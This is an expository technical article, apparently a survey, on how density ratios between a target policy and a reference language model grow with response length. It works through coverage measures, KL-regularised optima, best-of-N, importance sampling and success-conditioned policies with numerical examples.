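# How density ratios compound over long language-model responses

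## Responses, reference models and what coverage means

The density ratio of two language models is the probability that the first gives to a piece of text, divided by the probability that the second gives to the same text. It matters in training because developers usually have to train, test or approximate a better model using text from a model they already have. How well that works depends on how often the existing model produces the kind of text the better one would, a property that researchers call coverage. Language models generate text in small pieces, so the ratio for a long text is a product of many ratios, and much recent theory depends on how large that product becomes.

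### Generating a response token by token

Language models write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained on human judgments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a prompt x, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text. The prefix is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The finished response y has a length of H tokens.

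The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given its prefix:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1})

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly. Each factor depends on everything before it, so the rule does not assume that tokens are independent. If a model gives the first token of a three-token answer probability 0.5, the second 0.9 given the first, and the third 0.8 given the first two, the whole answer has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36.

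The symbol π stands for "policy", which in reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards for its actions) means a rule that gives each possible action a probability. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) treats the entire response as one action. This loses little, because the only chance events during generation are the model's own draws, but it makes the set of actions enormous. Ziegler's team had GPT-2 write continuations of just 24 tokens, and about 10¹¹³ such continuations are possible. That is too many to list, so practical methods have to work from samples.

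### The reference model and preference feedback

Training from feedback starts with a reference model, written π_ref. Developers usually pretrain it on a large body of text and then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this fine-tuning of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The target policy, written π, is the policy one wants to learn, evaluate or compete with.

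The feedback often consists of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent scores on an absolute scale, so they asked labelers to pick the best of four continuations. The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. In both projects, the responses came mostly or entirely from the reference model, at least at the start.

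To turn choices into numbers, most work uses the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It supposes that each response has a reward r(x, y) and that a labeler prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

The probability that one response is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the difference is 1, the response with the higher reward is preferred about 73% of the time; if it is 2, about 88%. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that outputs the reward r for any prompt and response, by choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable.

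The assumption is convenient but somewhat crude. It rules out circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also combines many people's preferences into one scale, although the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) therefore treats the labels as samples from the preferences of a population whose members may each have a different reward function. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that a true numerical reward exists where comparisons are the only evidence. These doubts affect which target policy is worth pursuing. Once the target is fixed, they don't affect the density ratio, because it compares two models and contains no reward.

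### Reward minus a penalty for drift

A policy trained to maximize the fitted reward and nothing else tends to go wrong. Ziegler and colleagues expected incoherent text from it, and they also wanted to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

J(π) = average of r(x, y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log density ratio, log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), over responses drawn from π. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The number β sets how strongly drift from the reference model is penalized. Ziegler's team tuned β to hold the divergence at 6 nats when rewarding vivid description and at 10 nats when rewarding cheerful text. Ten nats is a lot for such a short continuation, because the geometric mean of the density ratio is then e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

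The policy that maximizes this objective has a simple formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the formula into the objective shows that π* maximizes it. For each prompt, J(π) becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise.

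The optimum reweights the reference model's distribution, so a response with probability zero under π_ref keeps probability zero. If one response's reward is higher than another's by β, the odds of the first over the second are e (about 2.7) times what they were under π_ref. A small β therefore allows strong reweighting and, as shown in a later section, a large density ratio.

Z(x) is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible response. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) avoided computing it by solving the formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Both responses in a Bradley–Terry comparison share a prompt, so the Z terms cancel, leaving a difference of two log density ratios. Their method, DPO, fits that difference directly to the labelled pairs and needs no separate reward model.

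### The density ratio on a single token

Suppose a response is one token long, and the target policy picks the word "yes" with probability 0.6 while the reference model picks it with probability 0.06. The density ratio for "yes" is then 0.6 / 0.06 = 10. With β = 0.1 and equal rewards for all other tokens, the formula above produces this target when the reward for "yes" is only about 0.32 higher than theirs.

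Someone sampling from the reference model needs 1/0.06, or about 17, draws on average to see "yes" once. There is still about a 35% chance that "yes" won't appear in 17 draws, and getting a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes 49 draws.

The ratio is 10 while the wait is 17 because the target itself produces "yes" only six times in ten, so imitating the target takes somewhat fewer draws than finding the word. Rejection sampling, a method that goes back to John von Neumann, makes this exact. As Block and Polyanskiy (2023) describe it in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, the method draws from the reference and keeps each draw with probability equal to its density ratio divided by M, the largest density ratio. In the example M is 10. Suppose that the target and the reference divide the remaining probability among the other tokens in the same proportions. Out of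 1,000 reference draws, about 60 are "yes", and the procedure keeps all of them, along with about 40 of the other 940. The 100 surviving draws are 60% "yes", which matches the target, and each takes 10 reference draws on average. In general, it takes about M reference draws to get one draw from the target.

Ziegler and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. To estimate the best reward attainable at each level of KL divergence, they drew many continuations from the original model and reweighted them by exp(r/β). They reported that this took too much computation for larger divergences.

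Training depends on the ratio for a related reason. Reference samples provide little information about responses that the reference model seldom produces, and the target policy may produce those responses often. Suppose a reward model is perfect on every token except "yes", where its squared error is 1. Its average squared error is 0.06 over reference samples but 0.6 over the target's responses. The density ratio is the largest factor by which an average error can grow when moving from the reference model to the target policy.

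Better algorithms cannot remove this dependence in general. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied how to choose a good response using samples from π_ref and an imperfect reward model. They proved that for every algorithm there are cases where the expected reward of its response is at least ¼√(C · ε²) below the target's. Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on reference samples, and C, which must be at least 16 for the theorem, caps the target's density ratio, averaged over the target's own responses. With a root-mean-square error ε of 0.01 and C = 10,000, the shortfall in those cases is at least 0.25. This is a worst-case result, and a reward model whose errors fall on other responses would do less harm.

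Researchers condense the ratios into a single measure of coverage in several ways. The strictest measure is the largest ratio over all responses, here called the sequence coverage coefficient, which is 10 in the one-token example. Huang's average is about 6.2. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the coverage profile Cov_N, the probability that a response drawn from the target has a ratio of at least N. In the example, Cov₅ is 0.6 and Cov₂₀ is 0. The measures give similar results for one token, but for long responses, a single sequence that is very unlikely under the target can set the maximum while barely changing the profile.

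The coverage a method needs also depends on whether it can draw new samples. Song and colleagues proved that DPO, which trains on a fixed set of pairs, can fail unless the reference model π_ref covers every policy, including policies far from it. For methods that fit a reward model and then sample from the policy being trained, it is enough for π_ref to cover the policies within a limited KL divergence of it.

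### Three things that "sample efficiency" can mean

Sample efficiency can mean different things in papers on this subject. It can refer to how many labelled comparisons a method needs, or more broadly how many judgments from a person or an automatic checker. It can also refer to how many responses the method samples, labelled or not, or to how many model calls or how much computing time it uses.

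A single project can use orders of magnitude more sampled responses than human comparisons. For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues got good results from 5,000 human comparisons but used 2 million sampled continuations to train the policy. Each continuation was 24 tokens long, so generating them all took 48 million single-token steps.

A guarantee on the number of reward labels may also not extend to the number of sampled responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, counted the two separately for a simple family of policies, in which a weighted sum of d features of the response determines the density ratio. The number of labels can stay polynomial in d however poor the coverage is. But unless an algorithm labels a fixed share of all possible responses, the number of responses it must draw grows, in the worst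 case, in proportion to the coverage coefficient, up to a ceiling exponential in 1/β. Their construction hides one good response among a great many, and the algorithm must draw that response before it can recognize it with a single label.

Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many pairs of responses from π_ref and requests a label for a pair only if its features differ enough from those of the pairs already labelled. Poor coverage therefore increases the number of draws needed, but not the number of labels.

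This seems to conflict with *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025), where coverage determines how large a dataset the learner needs, but the two settings differ in who chooses which responses to label. With a fixed dataset, the labels go to whatever the data-generating policy produced, so each wasted response also wastes a label. A learner that can discard responses before requesting labels can draw many responses and label only a few.

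Computing time is separate from the number of labels and the number of responses. The XPO algorithm needs few labels and draws two responses per round, but Foster and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether its training step can run in polynomial time, even for their simple family. Computing time also depends on response length. A thousand responses of 10,000 tokens take about 400 times as many generation steps as a thousand responses of 24 tokens. Methods that restart from half-written responses make the response count an even less reliable guide to computing time, because they can make many calls to the model without finishing a new response.

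### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses to a prompt from the reference model, scores each with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. It doesn't change the model's parameters or need new labels, so the only computation it requires is generating and scoring the N responses.

Best-of-N is therefore the simplest test of coverage. Chen and colleagues show that if each response is either right or wrong and the scorer can tell which, a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to match a target policy with about N draws. Huang and colleagues tested an imperfect scorer on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy first rose with N and then fell, as the larger pool supplied more wrong answers that the reward model overrated. The researchers concluded that best-of-N is suboptimal under realistic coverage. Sriraman and Block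 partly disagree. They argue that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal if one measures how often the chosen response beats a reference response, instead of its expected reward. They agree that too large an N does harm.

They also doubt the common assumption that the density ratio has a fixed upper bound over all responses. They think it is unlikely to hold for non-binary rewards, because modern models write increasingly long responses. For a single token, a few dozen draws could overcome a ratio of 10. If every per-token ratio is modest, how large is the ratio for a response of 10,000 tokens, and does it matter?

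## How density ratios multiply with response length

Even if no per-token ratio exceeds 1.2, the product of the ratios over a 10,000-token response can reach 1.2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁷⁹². This maximum matters less the more rarely the target policy produces a response with such a ratio, and in many cases it practically never does. Researchers therefore measure the size of the product in several ways, and the four common measures can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude for the same pair of models.

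### Four measures of one product

Write w for the sequence ratio of a response y:

w(y) = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) = w₁ · w₂ · … · w_H

Here w_h is the per-token ratio at position h, given the prefix. The four measures appeared earlier for a single token. One of them, the mean of w over the target's responses, is the average that Huang and colleagues used in their lower bound. It is usually called the second moment because it equals the average of w² over responses drawn from the reference model, which follows from w · π_ref = π. It also equals 1 plus the chi-square divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

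All four quantities summarize how w varies over responses sampled from the target. The sequence coverage coefficient is the maximum of w, the second moment is its mean, and the KL divergence is the mean of its logarithm. The coverage profile Cov_N is the probability that w is at least N, so it describes the whole upper tail. Chen and colleagues point out in *The Coverage Principle* that the tail is more informative than the mean. The value of exp(KL) is at most the second moment, because the mean of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the mean. The second moment is at most the coverage coefficient, because a mean never exceeds the maximum.

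### An example with two tokens

In the simplest case, each model draws every token independently from its own fixed distribution. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. The reference model writes each with probability 0.5. The target model writes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, so the per-token ratio is 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B.

The product is largest when every step contributes the larger factor, 1.2, so the coverage coefficient is 1.2^H. Because the steps are independent, the second moment of the product is the product of the steps' second moments. Each step has second moment 0.5 · 1.2² + 0.5 · 0.8² = 1.04, so the product has second moment 1.04^H. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general identity that if one step has chi-square divergence χ², the second moment over H independent copies is (1 + χ²)^H.

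The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the KL divergence grows only in proportion to H. Each token contributes 0.6 · log 1.2 + 0.4 · log 0.8, or about 0.0201 nats. The table shows the results at three lengths. Its last row gives the smallest N for which at most 5% of the target's responses have a ratio of N or above.

| Measure | H = 100 | H = 1,000 | H = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence coverage coefficient | 8.3 × 10⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁷⁹ | 6.5 × 10⁷⁹¹ |
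| Second moment | 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 2.2 × 10¹⁷⁰ |
| KL divergence (nats) | 2.0 | 20.1 | 201.4 |
| exp(KL) | 7.5 | 5.6 × 10⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁸⁷ |
| N at which Cov_N falls to 5% | about 190 | about 10¹³ | about 5 × 10¹⁰¹ |

In this example, every row except the KL divergence itself grows exponentially with response length, but the rates are very different. A method whose resource needs scale with exp(KL) could handle responses several times as long as one whose needs scale with the coverage coefficient.

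The growth also depends strongly on the gap between the two models' probabilities at each token. For small gaps, halving the gap divides the KL divergence per token by about four. If the target wrote A with probability 0.51 instead of 0.6, a response of 10,000 tokens would have a KL divergence of 2.0 nats, the same as a response of 100 tokens in the original example.

### Why the largest ratio can mislead

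Only the response made entirely of A's has a ratio of 1.2^H. At H = 100, the target generates it with probability 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻²³. No practical number of samples from the target would contain it, so failing on it would have no measurable effect on a method that handled every other response well.

The example with probability 0.51 shows the problem more clearly. At 10,000 tokens, its second moment is about 55, and about 0.7% of the target's responses have a ratio above 1,000. The original example at 100 tokens has a second moment of 50, and about 0.5% of the target's responses have a ratio above 1,000. By these measures the two cases are almost equally hard, but the coverage coefficient is 10⁸⁶ in the first and 8 × 10⁷ in the second.

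The second moment has the same weakness in a milder form. At H = 1,000, most of its value comes from responses with around 692 A's, but the target averages 600 and writes 692 or more in only about one in a billion responses.

Some methods do depend on the largest ratio. Exact rejection sampling would take 83 million draws on average to produce one 100-token response in this example. Worst-case guarantees also often use the maximum, because it holds regardless of the reward model's errors. The maximum is a valid upper limit but a poor estimate of the ratio for a typical response.

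### How many samples importance sampling needs

Importance sampling estimates an average under the target using responses from the reference model. It draws n responses, multiplies each score by the response's ratio w, called its weight, and takes the mean. The weights make the estimate correct on average for any n. If every response scores 1, the right answer is 1, so comparing the mean of the weights with 1 is a simple test of whether n is large enough.

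In the two-token example at H = 1,000, a response with 600 A's, which is typical for the target, has a ratio of exactly exp(KL), or about 5.6 × 10⁸. The reference model writes 600 or more A's about once in 7 billion responses. In a million reference draws, the highest count is likely to be around 575. The target writes at least that many in about 95% of its responses, so the sample contains almost no responses with the counts typical of the target. The mean of the million weights is typically around 0.05.

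Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that exp(KL) is the right scale in general, provided that log w stays close to its average. With n = exp(KL + t) samples, the expected absolute error is at most

‖f‖ · (e^(−t/4) + 2 · √P(log w > KL + t/2))

where f is the score, ‖f‖ is its root mean square under the target, and P is a probability under the target. With n = exp(KL − t) samples, the chance that the mean weight reaches even 1 − δ is at most

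e^(−t/2) + P(log w ≤ KL − t/2) / (1 − δ)

Both bounds become small once t is well above the usual fluctuation of log w. A sample size above the threshold is then enough to estimate any score with a moderate root mean square, but with fewer samples the estimate is inaccurate even for a constant score.

In the example, log w has a mean of 0.02 · H and a standard deviation of about 0.2 · √H. At 10,000 tokens the standard deviation is a tenth of the mean, so log w is fairly concentrated. At 100 tokens both are about 2 nats, and exp(KL), which is 7.5, is not a reliable guide to the number of samples. Even at 1,000 tokens the standard deviation is 6.3 nats, and a change of one standard deviation changes the sample size by a factor of about 530. The estimate "roughly exp(KL)" is therefore approximate in the exponent, and the sample size itself can differ from it by a large factor.

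In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) considered a sequence of increasingly hard problems and showed that the importance-sampling estimate, divided by the true value, converges to 1 exactly when w/n tends to zero in probability under the target. They stated this for continuous variables, but the proof uses only the density ratio w, so it also holds for tokens. In terms of coverage, the condition is that Cov_N tends to zero at N = εn for every fixed ε > 0. The coverage profile therefore determines how many samples importance sampling needs, as it does for best-of-N sampling with a reliable scorer.

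For the two-token example, their result means that n must exceed exp(KL) by a factor whose logarithm grows faster than √H. A fixed multiple of exp(KL), such as a thousand or a million times, is not enough for arbitrarily long responses.

A more familiar approach uses the variance of the mean weight, which is the second moment of the weights minus 1, all divided by n. Bringing this variance down to 1 at H = 1,000 takes about 10¹⁷ samples. That is sufficient but more than necessary, because most of the variance comes from a few responses with enormous weights, which the sample will almost certainly not contain. *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals* (2022) adds that the estimate based on KL divergence can be arbitrarily more accurate than the variance, though a conservative user might still prefer to minimize the variance.

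Estimating the variance from the sample is worse than computing it, because the estimate can be small even when the method has failed. Chatterjee and Diaconis simulated a case equivalent to 100 tokens, where each token is A with probability 0.7 under the target and 0.5 under the reference. For samples of up to a million, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small and did not reflect the actual error. They also proved that, for any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably fall below that tolerance, however far apart the two distributions are. This happens because the estimate cannot account for heavily weighted responses that are missing from the sample.

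They suggested checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples. If one response accounts for a large share, n is too small. But a small share doesn't prove n is large enough. Suppose the reference distribution is uniform over a huge number of responses, while the target puts about half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. Until that response is sampled, all the weights are equal to about one half, and the check doesn't detect the problem.

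### From KL divergence to the coverage profile

The coverage profile is usually harder to calculate than the KL divergence, so a bound on one in terms of the other is useful. Chen and colleagues, in *The Coverage Principle*, use this one for N above e:

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

The proof uses the average of log w − 1 + 1/w over the target's responses. This average is at most the KL divergence, because the average of 1/w is at most 1. The expression is never negative, and it increases with w when w is above 1, so it is at least log N − 1, or log(N/e), for any response with a ratio of N or more. Such responses can therefore make up at most KL / log(N/e) of the target's responses, since a larger share would push the average above the KL divergence.

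At H = 100 and N = 1,000, the two-token example has a KL divergence of 2.01 nats and log(N/e) is 5.91, so the bound is 0.34. A response needs at least 73 A's to reach a ratio of 1,000. The target writes that many in only 0.46% of its responses, so the bound is about 70 times the actual probability.

At H = 1,000 and N = 10⁶, the bound is 20.1 / 12.8, or about 1.6, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The true value is about 84%, since any response with 585 or more A's has a ratio above a million. Coverage is poor in this case, but a bound above 1 doesn't by itself imply poor coverage.

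The inequality is nevertheless close to the best possible for a bound that uses only the KL divergence. For example, if a response is a single token that the target writes with probability 0.33 and the reference with probability 0.00033, the KL divergence is again 2.01 nats, but Cov₁₀₀₀ is 33%, just below the bound of 34%. The same KL divergence can therefore come from one large difference that occurs a third of the time or, as in the long response, from many small differences that produce a ratio of 1,000 only when there is an unusual number of A's.

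The same limitation makes the inequality greatly overestimate how many draws are needed. Chen and colleagues derive from it a budget of about exp(KL/ε) draws for best-of-N to come within ε of a good target. With ε = 0.05 and H = 100, the inequality itself requires N to be about 8 × 10¹⁷, although about 190 is enough to bring Cov_N down to 5%, and no response has a ratio above 8.3 × 10⁷. If the second moment is available, Markov's inequality bounds Cov_N by the second moment divided by N. In this case, that bound reaches 5% at N of about 1,000, which is much closer to 190.

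For longer responses, the KL divergence can also be large when the two models agree on almost all prompts. Suppose they agree exactly on 99% of prompts, while on the other 1% log w is close to 2,000 nats. The average KL divergence is 20 nats, almost the same as in the two-token example at H = 1,000, but only 1% of the target's responses have a ratio above a million. exp(20) samples would be far more than needed for the prompts where the models agree, and far too few for the rest. Log w is far from concentrated here, so the result of Chatterjee and Diaconis gives no reason to expect exp(KL) to be the right sample size.

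Chen and colleagues give a bound that is tighter for such mixtures. For each response, it sums the KL divergences between the two models' next-token distributions and caps the sum at log N before averaging. Cov_N is at most 2 / (log N − 1) times that average. In the example with 1% hard prompts and N = 10⁶, this gives about 2%, whereas the ordinary inequality gives more than 100%. A later section discusses whether models trained by next-token prediction have this kind of uneven error.

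### When tokens depend on the prefix

In real language models, next-token probabilities depend on the prefix, so the difference between the two models does too. The KL divergence is still a sum over positions. Each term is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, averaged over prefixes sampled from the target model. The sum grows in proportion to the response length H if the terms stay constant, more slowly if they shrink at later positions, and faster if they grow. However, the second moment of the density ratio is no longer the product of the per-step averages.

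A change to the two-token example shows how this can work in either direction. The reference still writes A and B with equal probability, but the target now differs from it only after an A, when it writes another A with probability 0.6. Half of the reference's tokens follow an A, so the average second moment per step is 1.02. Over 1,000 tokens, independent steps with that average would give a second moment of 1.02¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸. The actual second moment is about 4.5 × 10¹⁰ if the prompt is equally likely to end in either token. It is larger because each additional A leads to another position where the models differ, so large ratios tend to be followed by more large ratios.

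If the target instead differs only after a B, again writing A with probability 0.6, the average per step is still 1.02. But the second moment over 1,000 tokens is only about 1.6 × 10⁷, because every additional A leads to a position where the models agree. The survey by Chen, Zhuang and colleagues covers the general case of Markov chains, in which the next step depends only on the current state. As long as the chain gradually forgets its starting point, the growth rate is the spectral radius of an operator built from the two sets of transition probabilities. In this example the operator is a two-by-two table of the target's squared probabilities divided by the reference's, and its largest eigenvalue is 1.025 in the first case and 1.017 in the second.

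Dependence between steps can even remove the exponential growth. Chatterjee and Diaconis considered paths on a square grid that go from one corner to the opposite one by steps up or to the right. Under the reference, each step goes in either direction with probability one half until the path reaches the top or right edge, after which the remaining steps are forced. Under the target, all complete paths are equally likely. On a grid of side 1,000, a path has 2,000 steps, and the ratio for a single step can be almost 2. Multiplying that worst case over all steps gives a bound above 10⁶⁰⁰. Yet the largest ratio for any complete path is about 28, and exp(KL) is about 14. Large per-step ratios occur only in unusual positions near an edge, and a path that gets there has already accumulated small factors.

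Leaving factors out of the product does not reliably reduce the error. Reinforcement-learning researchers often use per-decision importance sampling, which weights each reward only by the ratios up to the step where it occurs. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the mean squared error of this method can still grow at least in proportion to 2^H, where H is the number of steps. It also proves that weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights, can need on the order of 2^H sampled sequences to reduce its error by a constant factor. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) finds that using fewer factors does not guarantee a lower variance, even at a fixed length. It also gives conditions under which using fewer factors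 does lower the variance, and conditions under which the variance grows polynomially instead of exponentially. For a language model that receives one reward at the end of its response, per-decision weighting changes nothing, because that reward is still weighted by the entire product.

In the extreme case, the reference gives zero probability to a transition that the target can make. The two distributions over whole sequences can still overlap, so the survey's first observation, that they are mutually singular (have no overlap at all), is wrong as stated. Suppose the two-token example also has a token C, which the target writes with probability 0.001 at each position and the reference never writes. Over 1,000 tokens, about 37% of the target's responses contain no C, and the reference can write all of these.

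The missing transition breaks absolute continuity, which requires that every response possible under the target also be possible under the reference. This condition can fail even when the two distributions still overlap substantially. When it fails, the coverage coefficient, the second moment and the KL divergence all become infinite. The coverage profile remains informative. As N grows, it levels off at 63%, the share of target responses that the reference can never produce. If C could appear only at one position, that share would be 0.1%, and the gap would hardly matter for most purposes.

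Finally, Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound in *The Coverage Principle* that shows when the ratio must grow, whatever the dependence between tokens. The bound uses the squared Hellinger distance between the two models' next-token distributions, added up along a response from the target. At each position, this distance is 1 minus the sum of √(p · q) over all tokens, where p and q are the two models' probabilities for a token. For any δ between 0 and 1, Cov_N is at least the probability that the total reaches log(N/δ), minus δ. In the original two-token example, the distance is about 0.005 at each token, so the total at 10,000 tokens is about 51. With δ = 0.1, the bound implies that at least 90% of the target's responses have a ratio above 10²⁰. Dependence between tokens can keep the ratio small only if it keeps this total small, which requires the two models to agree almost completely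 at most positions in the responses the target writes.

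## Which target policies make the product large

Whether the density ratio stays small over a long response depends on the target policy. Some targets limit the ratio by definition. If the target maximizes reward minus a KL penalty and the reward has a fixed range, the ratio has a limit that does not depend on length. If the target is the reference model restricted to its successful responses, the ratio depends only on how often the reference model succeeds. A target that reproduces one particular text has no such limit.

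### The optimum under a KL penalty

The optimal policy π* multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). To see what this does to individual tokens, define the soft value of a prefix s:

V(s) = β log E_ref[exp(r(x, y)/β) | s]

Here E_ref is the average over the reference model's continuations of s. The soft value is an average reward in which high rewards count for more, especially when β is small. For the prompt alone, V(x) equals β log Z(x). For a finished response, there is nothing left to average, so V is the reward.

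The probability that π* writes the prefix s is the sum of π*(y | x) over all responses that begin with s, which comes to π_ref(s | x) · exp(V(s)/β) / Z(x). Dividing this expression for the prefix with one more token, a, by the same expression for s gives the per-token ratio:

π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) = exp((V(s, a) − V(s)) / β)

A token therefore has a ratio above 1 exactly when it raises the soft value. In the product over a whole response, the soft value of each intermediate prefix appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms all cancel:

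w(y) = exp((r(x, y) − V(x)) / β)

If rewards lie between 0 and R, then V(x) is at least 0 and the ratio cannot exceed exp(R/β), however long the response is. With R = 1, this limit is about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and about 4.9 × 10⁸ for β = 0.05. The same limit caps the lower bound that Foster and colleagues proved on the number of sampled responses.

A reference model with a high average reward lowers the limit further, because V(x) is at least that average. If the average is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the ratio cannot exceed e⁴, or about 55.

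The KL divergence of π* from the reference model is at most R/β, which is 10 nats for R = 1 and β = 0.1. Over 10,000 tokens, this averages at most 0.001 nats per token, a twentieth of the figure in the earlier two-token example. With a fixed reward range, the limit on the target's average per-token divergence from the reference model therefore falls as responses get longer.

This derivation assumes that the only randomness comes from the model's own sampling. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the same condition for sequences of actions in general. It also shows that finding a policy whose regularized objective is within ε of the best is equivalent to finding one within ε/β nats of π*. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that allows 0.1 nats for the whole response, or an average of 0.0001 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. So even when the ratio has a fixed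 limit, longer responses require more accuracy per token.

### Rewards that grow with length

If a checker gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, R = 1 at any length, but R can grow with length if the score adds up over tokens or steps. For example, if each token can add up to 0.01, then R = 10 for a response of 1,000 tokens, and at β = 0.1 the limit on the ratio becomes e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³.

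The formula for π* alone doesn't rule out this growth, because any target with a finite density ratio is the KL-regularized optimum for the reward β log w. The two-token example corresponds to a reward of about 0.04 for every A at β = 0.1, and its ratio grows exponentially because the total reward has no fixed range.

But a wide reward range doesn't always make a target hard to reach. Suppose that each of the 1,000 tokens receives a reward of either 0 or 0.01, independently and with equal probability under the reference model. Nearly all of the reference model's responses then have a total reward close to 5. The largest ratio is about 1.5 × 10²¹, far below e¹⁰⁰, and the KL divergence is only 1.25 nats. If the entire reward of 10 instead depends on one event that has probability 10⁻³⁰ under the reference model, the KL divergence is about 69 nats. The reward range is the same in both cases,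 but in the second the target concentrates on responses that the reference model practically never writes.

Guarantees that assume a constant reward scale also weaken as rewards grow. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proves that, apart from a factor for the complexity of the reward functions, the number of samples needed is on the order of (D/β)² or 1/(βε), whichever is larger, where D is a coverage coefficient of the reference policy. If the reward grows in proportion to H, dividing it by H restores a constant scale, but keeping the problem unchanged requires dividing β and ε by H as well. Both terms then grow by a factor of H², even if D stays the same. This polynomial growth is much milder than an exponential increase in D would be.

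### Targets defined by success

The upper bound exp(R/β) also grows to infinity as β approaches zero. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, π* then approaches the success-conditioned policy, which is the reference model restricted to its successful responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Developers approximate this policy by sampling responses, keeping those that pass a check and fine-tuning the model on them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyzes what this procedure optimizes.

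If the reference model succeeds with probability p, conditioning on success divides the probability of each successful response by p, so the sequence ratio is 1/p on every successful response and 0 on all others. The sequence coverage coefficient, the second moment and exp(KL) all equal 1/p, and the coverage profile falls from 1 to 0 just above N = 1/p. If the reference model solves a problem 5% of the time, sampling one successful response takes 20 draws on average, whether the solution has 50 tokens or 50,000.

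The per-token ratio is the factor by which a token changes the chance of success, assuming the reference model writes the rest. Suppose this chance is 0.2 at the start, rises to 0.4 after a good opening, falls to 0.1 after a mistake, recovers to 0.5, and reaches 1 when the answer is complete. The ratios for these four changes are 2, 0.25, 5 and 2, and their product is 5, or 1/0.2.

For a positive β, the ratio of π* on a successful response is 1 / (p + (1 − p) · e^(−1/β)), which is close to the smaller of 1/p and e^(1/β). The table compares the two policies.

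| Reference model's success rate | Ratio of π* at β = 0.1 | Success rate of π* at β = 0.1 | Ratio of the success-conditioned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | over 99.9% | 2 |
| 10⁻³ | 957 | 96% | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 21,600 | 2.2% | 10⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 22,000 | 0.002% | 10⁹ |

On very hard problems, the KL penalty keeps the ratio small by making π* succeed almost as rarely as the reference model. A performance guarantee relative to π* is then easy to meet but not very useful. A policy that reliably solves such problems must have a ratio of about 1/p, where p is the reference model's probability of success.

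Length affects the success-conditioned policy only through p, but the effect can be large. Suppose success requires H steps, and the reference model gets each one right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. Each step contributes a ratio of only about 1.01, but the product, 1/p, is 2.7 at 100 steps, about 23,000 at 1,000 steps and about 4 × 10⁴³ at 10,000 steps. Every successful response has this same ratio, so the growth is not limited to the worst case. A later section considers whether steps in real tasks fail independently.

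If judgments of success are noisy, the ratio for a response is its chance of approval divided by the average chance p, so it is at most 1/p. Russo gives an example of two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and that the original policy chooses equally often. The ratios are 0.99 and 1.01, and conditioning on success raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%. A small ratio can therefore mean that the target policy barely improves on the original.

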